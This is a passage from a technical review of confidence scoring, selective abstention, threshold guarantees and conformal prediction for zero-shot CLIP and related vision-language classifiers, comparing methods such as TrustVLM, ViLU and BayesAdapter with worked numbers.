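$$\frac{64.18 - 0.21 \times 21.58}{1 - 0.21} \approx 75.5\%.$$

Both figures are inferred from the published gains; Ge and colleagues do not report them. By the same arithmetic, the flag marks about 46% of the wrong answers and about 7% of the right ones. The graded score allows more abstention. Accuracy was 26.5% on the 15,000 images with the least agreement, out of 50,000, so abstaining on them would give about 80% selective accuracy at 70% coverage.

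Abstaining helps less if the model already averages the 80 prompts. Averaging alone raises overall accuracy to 68.48% and accuracy on the flagged images from 21.58% to 41.05%, so a better prompt than the bare class name would have avoided many of the errors that the flag catches. On the unflagged images, the averaged prompts and the bare names give the same answers by definition, so selective accuracy is still about 75.5%. Abstaining therefore adds 7 points instead of 11, and about two in five of the withheld answers would have been right.

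The other difficulty is that Ge and colleagues compared agreement only with raw similarity, a weak score. With the same encoder, the softmax probability has an AUROC of 81.0 on ImageNet, about the level they report for agreement. The two figures come from different papers with different prompts, so a small difference would mean little. On EuroSAT, for instance, one paper gives the softmax probability of the ViT-B/32 model an AUROC of 64.1 and another gives 76.4. But the ImageNet figures show no sign that agreement has the 10-point advantage over the softmax probability that it had over raw similarity.

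Kalita and Singh compared softmax probability, margin and agreement across altered copies of an image, but for ordinary classifiers, not CLIP. They took four convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet, trained a final layer for each of four datasets, and classified every test image again after each of six mild changes, such as a 2° rotation or slight blur. The share of unchanged answers had an AUROC of 70.0, compared with 87.6 for the softmax probability. Among answers with a softmax probability of at least 0.9, the AUROC of agreement was no better than chance (50.8), while that of the margin was 77.3.

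They also explain why agreement adds so little. If a change to the image shifts the logits by a vector $\Delta$, the answer can flip only if a rival gains at least as much on the top class as the original margin, which requires

$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

Answers that flip tend to have small margins, and the softmax probability already ranks those low. Agreement could add information only if wrong answers shifted more than right ones with the same margin. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the size of the shift at a fixed margin predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 51.5. Agreement did add information when the images were corrupted by noise.

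The inequality holds for any shift in the logits, so it also applies to a new prompt. But changing the prompt may be more informative than changing the image, because a new prompt alters the class vectors and can expose a bias towards a class name that the softmax leaves in place. "Tusker" is a possible example, since CLIP assigned 96% of tusker images to other elephant classes. Whether this makes prompt agreement a better confidence score than CLIP's softmax probability is unknown, because Ge and colleagues did not compare the two.

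Measuring prompt agreement takes little compute because the text vectors can be computed once and reused. Each altered image, however, needs another run of the image encoder, and Kalita and Singh's six alterations made classification 8 to 15 times slower. They also found that averaging the probabilities over altered images worked better than counting disagreements. On networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, averaging raised AUROC from 92.0 to 93.9.

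### Comparing the image with other images

Errors made with high confidence are the hardest to catch. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) gives a medical example in which BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images, misclassified a melanoma with high confidence, while ordinary CLIP classified it correctly with less confidence. A threshold on BiomedCLIP's confidence could catch such an error only by also withholding many correct answers. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe this as a structural blind spot of the maximum softmax probability. The probability can be almost the same for two images that differ in ways that affect whether the answer is right.

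One remedy is to compare the image with other images as well as with class names. Sarkar and colleagues do this with a memory of captioned pictures. Their method, MA-PaPSP, leaves the classifier's answer alone and uses a separate CLIP-like model to score it:

1. Turn the image into a vector and retrieve the 15 most similar image-caption pairs from the memory.
2. Average the vectors of the 15 captions, giving more weight to the closer matches.
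3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and each class name.
4. Apply a softmax over the class names and use the predicted class's probability as the confidence score.

The average of several captions should describe the picture more steadily than the image vector alone. A single retrieved caption works much worse. The default memory contains about 15 million pairs collected from the web, so the method needs no labelled images from the task. It increases processing time per image only from 14.1 to 14.9 milliseconds.

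The main baseline is again raw similarity, this time from the separate scoring model. With a large SigLIP model in that role, the AURC results are as follows:

| Dataset | Raw similarity | MA-PaPSP |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 0.074 | 0.063 |
| OxfordPets | 0.169 | 0.114 |
| UCF101 | 0.113 | 0.088 |

Sarkar and colleagues repeated this with six scoring models. The memory lowered AURC in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, made no difference in one and raised it slightly in another. Asking Qwen-2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, to judge each answer gave AURCs of 0.070, 0.120 and 0.094. These are close to MA-PaPSP's results, but Qwen-2.5-VL is a far larger model.

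Most of this improvement could in principle come from step 4, since a softmax over class names is an ordinary normalisation. An ablation, which adds the two components separately, helps to test this:

| Components | Flowers102 | OxfordPets | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (raw similarity) | 0.172 | 0.143 | 0.178 |
| Caption averaging only | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.163 |
| Softmax only | 0.121 | 0.142 | 0.136 |
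| Both | 0.063 | 0.114 | 0.088 |

The "softmax only" row is in effect the scoring model's softmax probability, so it is the fair baseline. Adding the retrieved captions lowers AURC on all three datasets and nearly halves it on Flowers102.

However, the size of the gain is uncertain. The OxfordPets and UCF101 headings in the paper's ablation are evidently swapped, because the full method's results match those elsewhere in the paper only if the headings are switched. Even with the headings corrected, the ablation's raw similarity results don't match the main ones. On Flowers102, raw similarity scores 0.172 in the ablation but 0.074 in the main comparison, and the 0.074 result is better than the ablation's softmax result.

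The figures are also hard to reconcile with other work. On OxfordPets, *To Trust Or Not To Trust* reports an AURC of 0.021 for CLIP's plain softmax probability, a fifth of what MA-PaPSP achieved with a stronger model. The set-ups must differ in an important way, so Sarkar and colleagues' results are useful only for comparisons within their own study.

The choice of memory can matter more than the method. With a memory made only of flower pictures, AURC was 0.062 on Flowers102 but rose to 0.228 on OxfordPets and 0.232 on UCF101, both worse than using no memory. This makes sense, because the captions nearest a photo of a dog would all describe flowers. Memories built from each task's own training images gave 0.076 on OxfordPets and 0.078 on UCF101, better than the general memory. However, a user who has such images is no longer in a zero-shot setting.

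*To Trust Or Not To Trust* proposes TrustVLM, which uses labelled images directly. For each class, it averages the vectors of 16 labelled examples into a prototype. It then adds CLIP's maximum softmax probability to the cosine similarity between the image and the prototype of the predicted class. If CLIP calls a dog a seaplane, the image will probably be unlike the seaplane prototype, and the total will be low.

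Prototypes from CLIP's own image encoder raised average AUROC over the ten datasets from 82.2 to 84.7, and prototypes from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, raised it to 87.0. Similarity to the prototype had a lower AUROC (77.2) than the softmax probability when used alone, so the two must contain partly different information. The benefit varied a lot between datasets. AUROC rose from 85.9 to 95.1 on Flowers102 and from 76.4 to 85.5 on EuroSAT, but by only 0.1 points on StanfordCars and OxfordPets. One labelled image per class was enough to beat the softmax probability on average, and more than four added little.

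Distances between image vectors don't always help. In *ShiftGuard*, adding such a distance to a trained classifier's confidence scores lowered AUROC from 92.4 to 88.1. Shin and Kim explain that this can happen because much of what these distances measure is how well the classes separate, which a trained classifier's softmax probability already reflects. CLIP's probability comes from comparing images with text, so prototypes can add more information, especially if they come from a different encoder.

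But anyone who has the prototypes can also use them to classify. *To Trust Or Not To Trust* tests this by adding the class probabilities from the DINOv2 prototypes to CLIP's own:

| Use of the prototypes | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum softmax probability) | 63.6 | 82.2 | 0.189 |
| Confidence only | 63.6 | 87.0 | 0.168 |
| Confidence and classification | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.112 |

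Using the labels to improve the answers lowered AURC much more than using them only to detect errors, even though AUROC fell by almost 3 points.

### Training a network to predict the errors

ViLU, the error predictor that Lafon and colleagues trained, takes this further by learning from CLIP's mistakes. It does not change CLIP and needs only the vectors that CLIP produces. For each image, it combines three inputs:

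- the image vector;
- the text vector of the predicted class;
- a weighted average of all the class vectors, with weights that depend on the image. An attention layer learns how to set them, so the average can reflect which rivals are plausible.

A small four-layer network turns these inputs into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that CLIP is wrong. It trains on images with known classes, each marked by whether CLIP classified it correctly. Training gives errors extra weight when they are rare.

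The table below compares confidence scores on the same CLIP ViT-B/32 answers, so differences in accuracy can't affect the comparison. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that the classifier would still accept at a threshold that keeps 95% of the right ones.

| Score | Trained on labelled images of the task | Average AUROC, 13 datasets | Errors accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | no | 81.8 | 70.6 |
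| BayesVLM | no | 84.2 | 65.1 |
| Rel-U | yes | 80.7 | 68.6 |
| Loss predictor, image vector only | yes | 85.0 | 57.4 |
| ViLU | yes | 93.2 | 29.9 |

At this threshold, the softmax probability lets through more than two-thirds of the errors, and ViLU lets through less than a third. ViLU had the best AUROC on every dataset. Its smallest improvement over the softmax probability was 5.3 points, on Aircraft, and its largest was on EuroSAT, where AUROC rose from 64.1 to 98.8.

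Error predictors trained with labels can do worse than the softmax probability. Rel-U, which learns which classes CLIP tends to confuse, had a lower average AUROC than the softmax probability. On ImageNet, a network given only the image vector reached 78.7, also below the softmax probability. Adding the vector of the predicted class, which identifies the answer being judged, raised this to 88.8, and adding a summary of the rival classes raised it by less than a point more. The rival classes mattered more in a test on image captions, where the list of options changed from batch to batch.

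ViLU needed about 2.5% of ImageNet's training data to outperform the softmax probability. That is still about 32,000 labelled images, or 32 per class. On EuroSAT, which has only ten classes, it needed an even smaller share.

A zero-shot user needs an error predictor that works on tasks it wasn't trained for. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million image-caption pairs from the web, and applied it to 12 datasets without further training. For this test, they also gave it CLIP's softmax probability as an input. The average share of errors accepted fell only from 70.5% to 68.6%. In Lafon and colleagues' own results, ViLU did worse on four datasets (CIFAR-10, Food101, DTD and StanfordCars), although they write that it did better on all 12. On StanfordCars, the share rose from 73.4% to 84.1%.

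Training ViLU on the combined training sets of all 12 tasks lowered the average to 63.1%, but it was still worse than the softmax probability on five tasks. Most of ViLU's advantage therefore seems to come from learning the specific mistakes CLIP makes on a given task.

BayesVLM looks more useful when there are no labels. Without any training, it estimates how uncertain the weights of CLIP's two encoders are and carries that uncertainty into the predictions. In Lafon and colleagues' comparison, it beat the softmax probability on 12 of the 13 datasets, by 2.4 points of AUROC on average, but was almost 5 points worse on Aircraft. ORCA, a method from 2025, checks an image against concepts that a language model writes for each class. It gained a little over a point on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, according to *To Trust Or Not To Trust*.

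Labelled images make much larger gains possible, but it seems better to use them first to improve the classifier and then to train an error predictor on the mistakes that remain. On EuroSAT, the CLIP model that Lafon and colleagues tested was right only 35.8% of the time, so even a perfect error predictor would have to withhold nearly two-thirds of the model's answers. With 16 labelled images for each of the ten classes, TrustVLM's prototypes raised the accuracy of a slightly stronger CLIP model on the same dataset from 42.1% to 83.6%.

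## Whether a stated confidence level delivers the accuracy it promises

Whichever confidence score a user picks, they have to choose a threshold. Someone who wants 99% accuracy can use a nominal threshold and have the model answer only when the score is above 0.99, which treats the score as a probability. Alternatively, they can tune the threshold: label some images, see which answers are wrong, and look for a score above which errors are rare enough. The tuned threshold could be 0.6 or 0.9997.

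Good ranking isn't enough to make a nominal threshold work. Model B in the earlier share-price example ranked its predictions perfectly, but its scores never exceeded 0.60, so with a nominal threshold of 0.99 it would never answer. If its scores were all above 0.99 but in the same order, it would answer every time, including when it was wrong. A tuned threshold would work equally well in both cases.

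### Nominal thresholds in CLIP adapters

*BayesAdapter* (Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether eight CLIP adapters are as accurate as their confidence thresholds imply. An adapter adds a small set of trainable weights to CLIP's frozen encoders and learns them from a few labelled images, so none of these classifiers is zero-shot. The tests covered the eleven standard datasets, two image encoders and 1 to 32 labelled images per class. An adapter counts as reliable at 99% if at least 99% of its answers with confidence above 0.99 are right, and the same rule applies at lower levels. Coverage, the share of images an adapter answers, matters only for adapters that pass, because answering more images is no advantage if too many of the answers are wrong.

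These are the averages with the ViT-B/16 encoder:

| Adapter | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Coverage at 99% | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 62.8 | 20.2 | fails | fails | fails |
| Tip-Adapter | 64.4 | 31.3 | fails | fails | fails |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 66.3 | 29.4 | fails | fails | fails |
| LP++ | 76.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 17.9 | 35.9 |
| CLAP | 77.0 | 5.4 | 12.5 | 29.4 | 51.9 |
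| TaskRes | 76.9 | 4.5 | 14.9 | 31.9 | 53.0 |
| CrossModal | 75.9 | 3.9 | 17.3 | 34.3 | 54.4 |
| BayesAdapter | 76.4 | 3.8 | 21.9 | 39.9 | 59.8 |

The five adapters that pass have nearly the same accuracy, but their coverage at 99% varies more than threefold and rises steadily as ECE falls. The order is the same with the other encoder, ResNet-50. Better calibration therefore seems to let a classifier classify more images with a nominal threshold.

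ECE alone doesn't show whether an adapter will pass, because it ignores the direction of the error. With ResNet-50, Tip-Adapter is overconfident and fails at the 99% and 95% confidence levels with an ECE of 7.8, while LP++ is underconfident and passes at every level despite a higher ECE of 13.8. An underconfident classifier easily reaches the stated accuracy, but it classifies fewer images than it could.

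### The cost of underconfidence

CLAP, the most accurate adapter in the table, shows how high that cost can be. It replaces each class's text vector $t_c$ with a trained vector $w_c$, chosen to minimise

$$\sum_{n} -\log p_{y_n}(x_n; W) \;+\; \sum_{c} \lambda_c \lVert w_c - t_c \rVert^2,$$

where $W$ is the full set of trained vectors. The first sum penalises a low probability on the true class of each labelled image. The second penalises moving away from the text vectors, with a strength $\lambda_c$ for each class, so that a handful of examples can't pull the classifier too far. More labelled images raise CLAP's accuracy, but its calibration gets worse. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues blame the second penalty, which becomes too restrictive as the number of examples grows.

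In one run on EuroSAT with four labelled images per class, CLAP gave no answer a confidence above 0.99, so its coverage was zero. In the same run, BayesAdapter answered 10.5% of the images, and more than 99% of those answers were right. CLAP may well have ranked its answers well enough to reach 99% accuracy at some lower threshold, but a user would have needed more labels to find that threshold.

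BayesAdapter uses the same kind of classifier but learns a distribution $q(W)$ over the class vectors instead of a single set. It minimises

$$\sum_{n} E_{W \sim q}\bigl[-\log p_{y_n}(x_n; W)\bigr] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\bigr).$$

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far $q$ is from a prior distribution $p$ centred on the text vectors. To classify an image, BayesAdapter draws several sets of class vectors from $q$, computes the softmax probabilities with each, and averages them. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues prove that CLAP's solution is the single most probable set of vectors in the same kind of model, and they attribute BayesAdapter's better calibration to its use of the whole distribution.

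Coverage also seems to depend on how strongly the prior pulls towards the text vectors. In a separate test with ResNet-50, widening the prior's standard deviation from 0.01 to 1 raised coverage at 99% from 9.2% to 12.0%, though accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.7%. Some of BayesAdapter's advantage over CLAP may therefore come from a looser constraint.

Lowering the confidence of a model that is already underconfident makes its calibration worse. SaLS, which restores the zero-shot spread of the logits, raised CLAP's expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.6 to 10.3 with ResNet-50. It also worsened the calibration of five of the seven older adapters.

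### What the averages hide

BayesAdapter passes at every level on average, but not on every dataset. With ViT-B/16 it fails at 99% on ImageNet for every number of labelled images, and it usually fails on SUN397 and DTD. On ImageNet with 32 labelled images per class, CLAP passes with 10.6% coverage, probably because it is underconfident, which also reduced its coverage to zero in the EuroSAT run. BayesAdapter passes on ImageNet at 95%, so it fails there only at very high confidence levels.

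A method that fails on average can also pass on a single dataset. The linear probe fails at every confidence level on average, but with 32 labelled images per class it passes at 99% on Caltech101 and classifies 81.7% of the images, compared with 74.2% for BayesAdapter. A user with a single task who relies on the averages could therefore reject a good method or trust a bad one.

BayesAdapter's average coverage of 21.9% apparently includes images from datasets where it missed the accuracy target. Counting coverage on those datasets as zero would lower the average to about 18%. The average also combines datasets with very different coverage. With 32 labelled images per class, BayesAdapter answers 74% of images on Caltech101 but only 6% on Aircraft.

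Passing can also mean little when coverage is tiny. In the EuroSAT run, Tip-Adapter-F passed at 99% while answering only 21 of the 8,100 test images (0.26% coverage). All 21 answers must have been right, but the true error rate could still be as high as 13%.

Even when a model's answers are 99% accurate overall, they may be less accurate for some classes, and other classes may get no answers at all. With ViT-B/16, BayesAdapter's answers at the 99% level included at least one image from 72% of the classes on average, and CLAP's from 52%. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) reports that zero-shot CLIP predicts some ImageNet classes far too often, and that a higher threshold can make its answers even more uneven across classes. On UCF101, *Unsupervised Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) took the 16 most confident images for each class and found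 that a class's average confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy.

### The missing zero-shot result

Morales-Álvarez and colleagues do not report this test for zero-shot CLIP. The closest substitute is a version of BayesAdapter whose prior is so narrow that the class vectors can hardly move from the text vectors. With ResNet-50, its accuracy was 58.7%, and its coverage at the 99% level was 3.1%, compared with 9.2% for the usual prior. These two coverage figures are comparable only with each other, since the usual prior has 13.4% coverage in the main results. The narrow prior's low coverage suggests that zero-shot CLIP would classify few images at this level, but doesn't show whether it would reach the promised accuracy on each dataset.

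A later study, *LiRA-CLIP* (Khamisi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. All eight of its baselines are few-shot adapters. It applied the test to six of the datasets. Its adapter estimates how much more likely an image's vector is under each class than under a general background, then combines this estimate with CLIP's logits, giving the estimate more weight when CLIP's top two classes are close. With ViT-B/16, the adapter had 21.9% coverage at 99%, against 16.6% for BayesAdapter on the same datasets. For a new task, it only needs simple statistics of the labelled images. However, Khamisi and colleagues chose its three mixing settings on 120 labelled practice tasks, built from other classes of five of the six datasets.

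Zero-shot CLIP's ECE on ImageNet is only 1.96, but this doesn't guarantee that its most confident answers are as accurate as stated. If a fifth of its answers have a confidence above 0.99, their accuracy could still be as low as 89%. The adapters' results don't apply to the zero-shot model. Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) that popular ways of adapting CLIP made its calibration substantially worse than the zero-shot model's when the test images differed from the training images. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy could therefore match its stated confidence more closely than some adapters' does, while it answers fewer images.

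Raising the threshold doesn't repair an overconfident score. Suppose only 95% of the answers with a score of 0.99 are right. A threshold accepts or rejects all of these answers together, so whenever it accepts them, 5% will be wrong. Fisch and colleagues aim for what they call selective calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy among the answered images:

$$E[C \mid S = s,\; g = 1] = s,$$

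where $C$ is 1 for a right answer, $S$ is the confidence score and $g = 1$ means that the classifier answers. If $g$ depends only on $S$, this is ordinary calibration restricted to the scores above the threshold. They instead train a separate network to abstain where the confidence itself is unreliable. Compared with typical methods such as thresholding confidence, this reduced calibration error, averaged over coverages, by 18–25%. But the network needs labelled training images, which a zero-shot user doesn't have.

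### Tuning the threshold with a guarantee

A user with some labelled images can tune the threshold instead. *Exploiting the relationship between visual and textual features in social networks* (2021) did this for zero-shot CLIP on Instagram photographs. The researchers labelled a sample from the ten classes that CLIP predicted most often, compared several thresholds, and found that about 0.6 best separated right answers from wrong ones. But accuracy depended heavily on the class, and a single threshold can easily fail to account for that. CLIP was usually right about "skyscraper" and "bridge" but usually wrong about "hospital" and "shower".

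The threshold that looks best on a small sample may also owe its position to luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed a procedure that allows for this, called selection with guaranteed risk. The user chooses a target error rate and an acceptable probability of missing it, $\delta$. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Classify $m$ labelled images and sort them by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle of the list and count the errors among the images at or above it.
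3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate at that threshold.
4. If the limit is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. After $\log_2 m$ rounds, rounded up, return the final threshold and its upper limit.

If $k$ of the $n$ answered images are wrong, the upper limit is the error rate $b$ at which so few errors would be unlikely:

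$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'.$$

Here $\delta'$ is $\delta$ divided by the number of rounds. Suppose a user has 1,000 labelled images, a target of 5% and $\delta = 0.05$. There are ten rounds, so $\delta' = 0.005$. The first three might go like this:

| Round | Images answered | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 4.2% | lower |
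| 2 | 750 | 30 | 4.0% | 6.2% | higher |
| 3 | 625 | 17 | 2.7% | 4.9% | lower |

In the second round, the observed error rate is below the target, but 750 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above 5%. With more labelled images, the upper limit on the true rate would be closer to the observed rate, and the user could let the model answer for more images.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used about 25,000 labelled images to set the threshold, another 25,000 to check it, and $\delta = 0.001$:

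| Target error rate | Error rate on the other images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 4.74% | 48.8% |
| 10% | 9.88% | 65.0% |
| 20% | 19.55% | 86.8% |

The error rate stayed just below the target each time. The procedure uses scores only to order the images, so it works equally well with badly calibrated scores. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the classifier learned its task, so it would also apply to zero-shot CLIP, though coverage would differ. If the score ranks errors badly, the final upper limit on the error rate can be far from the target, so the user should check that limit before relying on the threshold.

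The guarantee assumes that the labelled images and the later ones are drawn independently from the same distribution, so a threshold tuned on photographs has no guarantee on drawings (see the next section). Even within the same distribution, the guarantee covers average accuracy over all answered images, not accuracy on each class.

### How many labels a promise of 99% needs

The calculation is simplest for a threshold fixed beforehand, such as a nominal 0.99 that a user wants to check. If all $n$ answered images are right, only the term with $j = 0$ remains in the formula, which becomes $(1-b)^n = \delta$. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the user therefore needs

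$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or the 299 error-free answers mentioned earlier. Each error raises the requirement:

| Errors found | Answered images needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Images on which the classifier abstains don't count towards these numbers. At 20% coverage, a user would have to run the classifier on about 1,500 images to get 299 answers, but label only those 299.

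A classifier needs to be much better than 99% accurate to be likely to pass. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 answers is only 22%. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A user should therefore plan to label more than the minimum and decide how many before looking at the results, because adding images until the test passes would invalidate the confidence level.

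Trying several thresholds requires the correction described earlier, which divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. Testing 20 thresholds fixed in advance raises the minimum from 299 error-free answers to only 597, and testing 100 raises it to 757. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the correction small by halving the range of candidate thresholds each round, so 5,000 labelled images require only 13 rounds. Choosing the threshold on one labelled sample and checking it once on a fresh one requires no correction.

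### Whether this still counts as zero-shot

If labels only set the threshold, they don't change which class CLIP predicts. The predictions are still zero-shot, but the choice of which ones to give and any guarantee about their accuracy depend on labels. It seems fairest to call this a zero-shot classifier with a supervised threshold. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* uses labelled images to build the confidence score itself, though its basic form leaves CLIP's predictions unchanged. BayesAdapter and the other adapters use labels to change the predictions, so they are few-shot classifiers.

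Ge and colleagues avoided the need for labels by abstaining whenever changing the prompt or flipping the image changed CLIP's answer. But this yes-or-no rule doesn't let the user choose an error rate, and without labels nobody can tell what the error rate will be on a new task.

Labelled images can also be used to improve the classifier instead of checking a threshold. In the previous section's EuroSAT example, 160 labelled images were enough to double CLIP's accuracy, which is about half the number needed to verify a promised accuracy of 99%. On ImageNet, 16 labelled images per class would mean 16,000 labels, so checking a threshold would take far fewer.

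The images used to adapt a classifier shouldn't also be used to calibrate its confidence, because the classifier is likely to perform better on them than on new images. The same problem arises in conformal prediction, which uses a labelled calibration set to produce a list of candidate classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction for Zero Shot Models* (2025) notes that adapting the model on the calibration images breaks the assumption that they are interchangeable with the test images, so the lists no longer contain the true class with the chosen probability. *LATA* (2026) makes the same point about few-shot adapters.

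The stated level in conformal prediction also differs from selective accuracy. It is how often the model's list of possible classes should contain the true class, rather than how often its top answer should be right. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested a rule that abstains when the list has more than five classes. Zero-shot CLIP answered 47% of the images. For those images, the list contained the true class 88% of the time, but CLIP's top answer was right only 69% of the time.

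## What happens to abstention when the images change

A tuned threshold's guarantee holds only if later images resemble the labelled images used to tune it. A threshold set on photographs may be applied to drawings, blurred pictures or images from a new camera, a change known as distribution shift. Because CLIP has no training set for the task, the relevant shift is between the images used to set the threshold or temperature and the images CLIP later classifies.

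*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the images look different but show the same classes, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. Heng and Soh argue that covariate shift matters more for vision-language models, because a user can change the list of class names to suit the task. Most of the tests below concern covariate shift.

### Three ways an old threshold can fail

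Suppose a classifier gives only three scores, and a user has set the threshold at 0.9 on photographs. The table shows what could happen to the same threshold on drawings, with 1,000 images in each row:

| Images | Score 0.99 | Score 0.90 | Score 0.60 | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 300, 99% right | 300, 90% right | 400, 60% right | 60% | 94.5% |
| Drawings, overconfident | 300, 95% right | 300, 70% right | 400, 30% right | 60% | 82.5% |
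| Drawings, ranking lost | 300, 70% right | 300, 70% right | 400, 70% right | 60% | 70% |
| Drawings, low confidence | 100, 99% right | 100, 90% right | 800, 60% right | 20% | 94.5% |

The overconfident classifier still tends to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so raising the threshold to 0.99 would restore 95% accuracy at 30% coverage. However, the user would need labelled drawings to find that threshold. If confidence no longer separates correct answers from wrong ones, no threshold helps. If the classifier is underconfident, the answers it gives are as accurate as before, but it leaves 800 images to a person instead of 400.

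Real shifts can combine these failures. For example, zero-shot CLIP's ECE is 1.96 on ImageNet but 8.33 on ImageNet-A, so its confidence is a less reliable estimate of its accuracy on ImageNet-A, regardless of how well it ranks correct predictions above wrong ones.

When Ortiz tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on video question answering, cutting the number of frames from about 18 to 6 at the same threshold mainly lowered coverage. Coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while the error rate among the answers stayed at about 9%. Ortiz objects that the model's median confidence was still 0.9 after it lost two-thirds of the frames, but the error rate without abstention rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so there was little reason for confidence to fall much further.

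### Ranking errors on drawings and corrupted images

Heng and Soh tested abstention with DFN CLIP, a large zero-shot model trained on filtered web data. Their test sets included ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They used the most severe level.

More errors raise AURC even when the ranking is unchanged, so they also report a normalised version:

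$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC of a perfect ordering}}{\text{error rate} - \text{AURC of a perfect ordering}}.$$

It is 0 for a perfect ordering and about 1 for a score with no information. For the ten answers used earlier to illustrate risk-coverage curves, it is (0.153 − 0.065)/(0.300 − 0.065), or 0.37. These are the results for the margin, the top class's lead over the runner-up:

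| Test images | Error rate (inferred) | AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16% | 0.048 | 0.246 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 | 17% | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch | 21% | 0.068 | 0.234 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-C | 33% | 0.126 | 0.226 |

The error rates are the ones consistent with both AURC and its normalised version. Heng and Soh's text gives an ImageNet accuracy of 80.39%, which is not consistent with those two values. AURC more than doubles between the first row and the last, but the normalised version hardly changes. The model makes more errors on the harder images, but its margin seems to rank them about as well as it ranks the easier ones.

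However, each shifted set is mixed with ordinary ImageNet photographs. If drawings tend to have smaller margins and more errors, separating drawings from photographs improves the score's measured performance. The ranking could be worse on drawings alone than the table suggests.

The margin is a better guide here than Heng and Soh's softmax score. On ImageNet, their score has the same normalised AURC as raw similarity (0.542), which suggests they computed it at a much higher temperature than CLIP's usual one. At the usual temperature, the softmax probability should rank images in nearly the same order as the margin.

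Labelled photographs can improve the ranking even when drawings are in the mix. Heng and Soh start from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. It implies that the best possible score for an image $x$ is

$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

where $p_c$ is the density of images the classifier gets right and $p_w$ the density of those it gets wrong. To estimate this ratio, they sort labelled ImageNet photographs by whether CLIP classified them correctly. They then compare a new image's distance to its nearest neighbours in each group, and add the margin. AURC fell on all seven test sets, for example from 0.068 to 0.061 on the mixture with drawings and from 0.126 to 0.113 on the one with corrupted images. With only about one labelled photograph per class, the combined score was no better than the margin alone on ImageNet.

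Moving to a different task can worsen the ranking much more. The AUROC of CLIP's softmax probability is almost 17 points lower on EuroSAT's satellite images than on ImageNet, and even BayesVLM reached only 74.3 on EuroSAT. Lafon and colleagues warn that both scores become unreliable where CLIP is inaccurate, and that users can't predict where that will happen.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction handles doubt differently, by returning several candidate classes instead of withholding an answer. The split version keeps a labelled calibration set apart from any training data. With zero-shot CLIP there is no training on the task, so the labels only set a threshold:

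1. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1 for a 90% target.
2. Run the classifier on $n$ labelled images and give each a score that is higher when its true class looks less plausible. The simplest score, LAC, is one minus the true class's probability.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For each new image, calculate the score that every class would have if it were the true one. Return all the classes at or below the threshold.

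Suppose the target is 80% and there are nine labelled images, whose true classes have probabilities of 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.66, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.08. Here $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest LAC score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30. An image with probabilities of 0.79 for tabby cat, 0.17 for lynx and 0.04 for fox gets a set containing only "tabby cat". If the probabilities for those classes were 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the set would contain "tabby cat" and "lynx".

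If the new image comes from the same source as the nine, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the true class. This argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the labelled and new images is equally likely. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, although a poor classifier will produce larger sets.

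The 80% in this example is conformal coverage, the share of images whose prediction set contains the true class. In selective prediction, coverage means the share of images the model answers. A conformal predictor returns a set for every image, so it abstains only if the user adds a rule for which sets count as abstentions.

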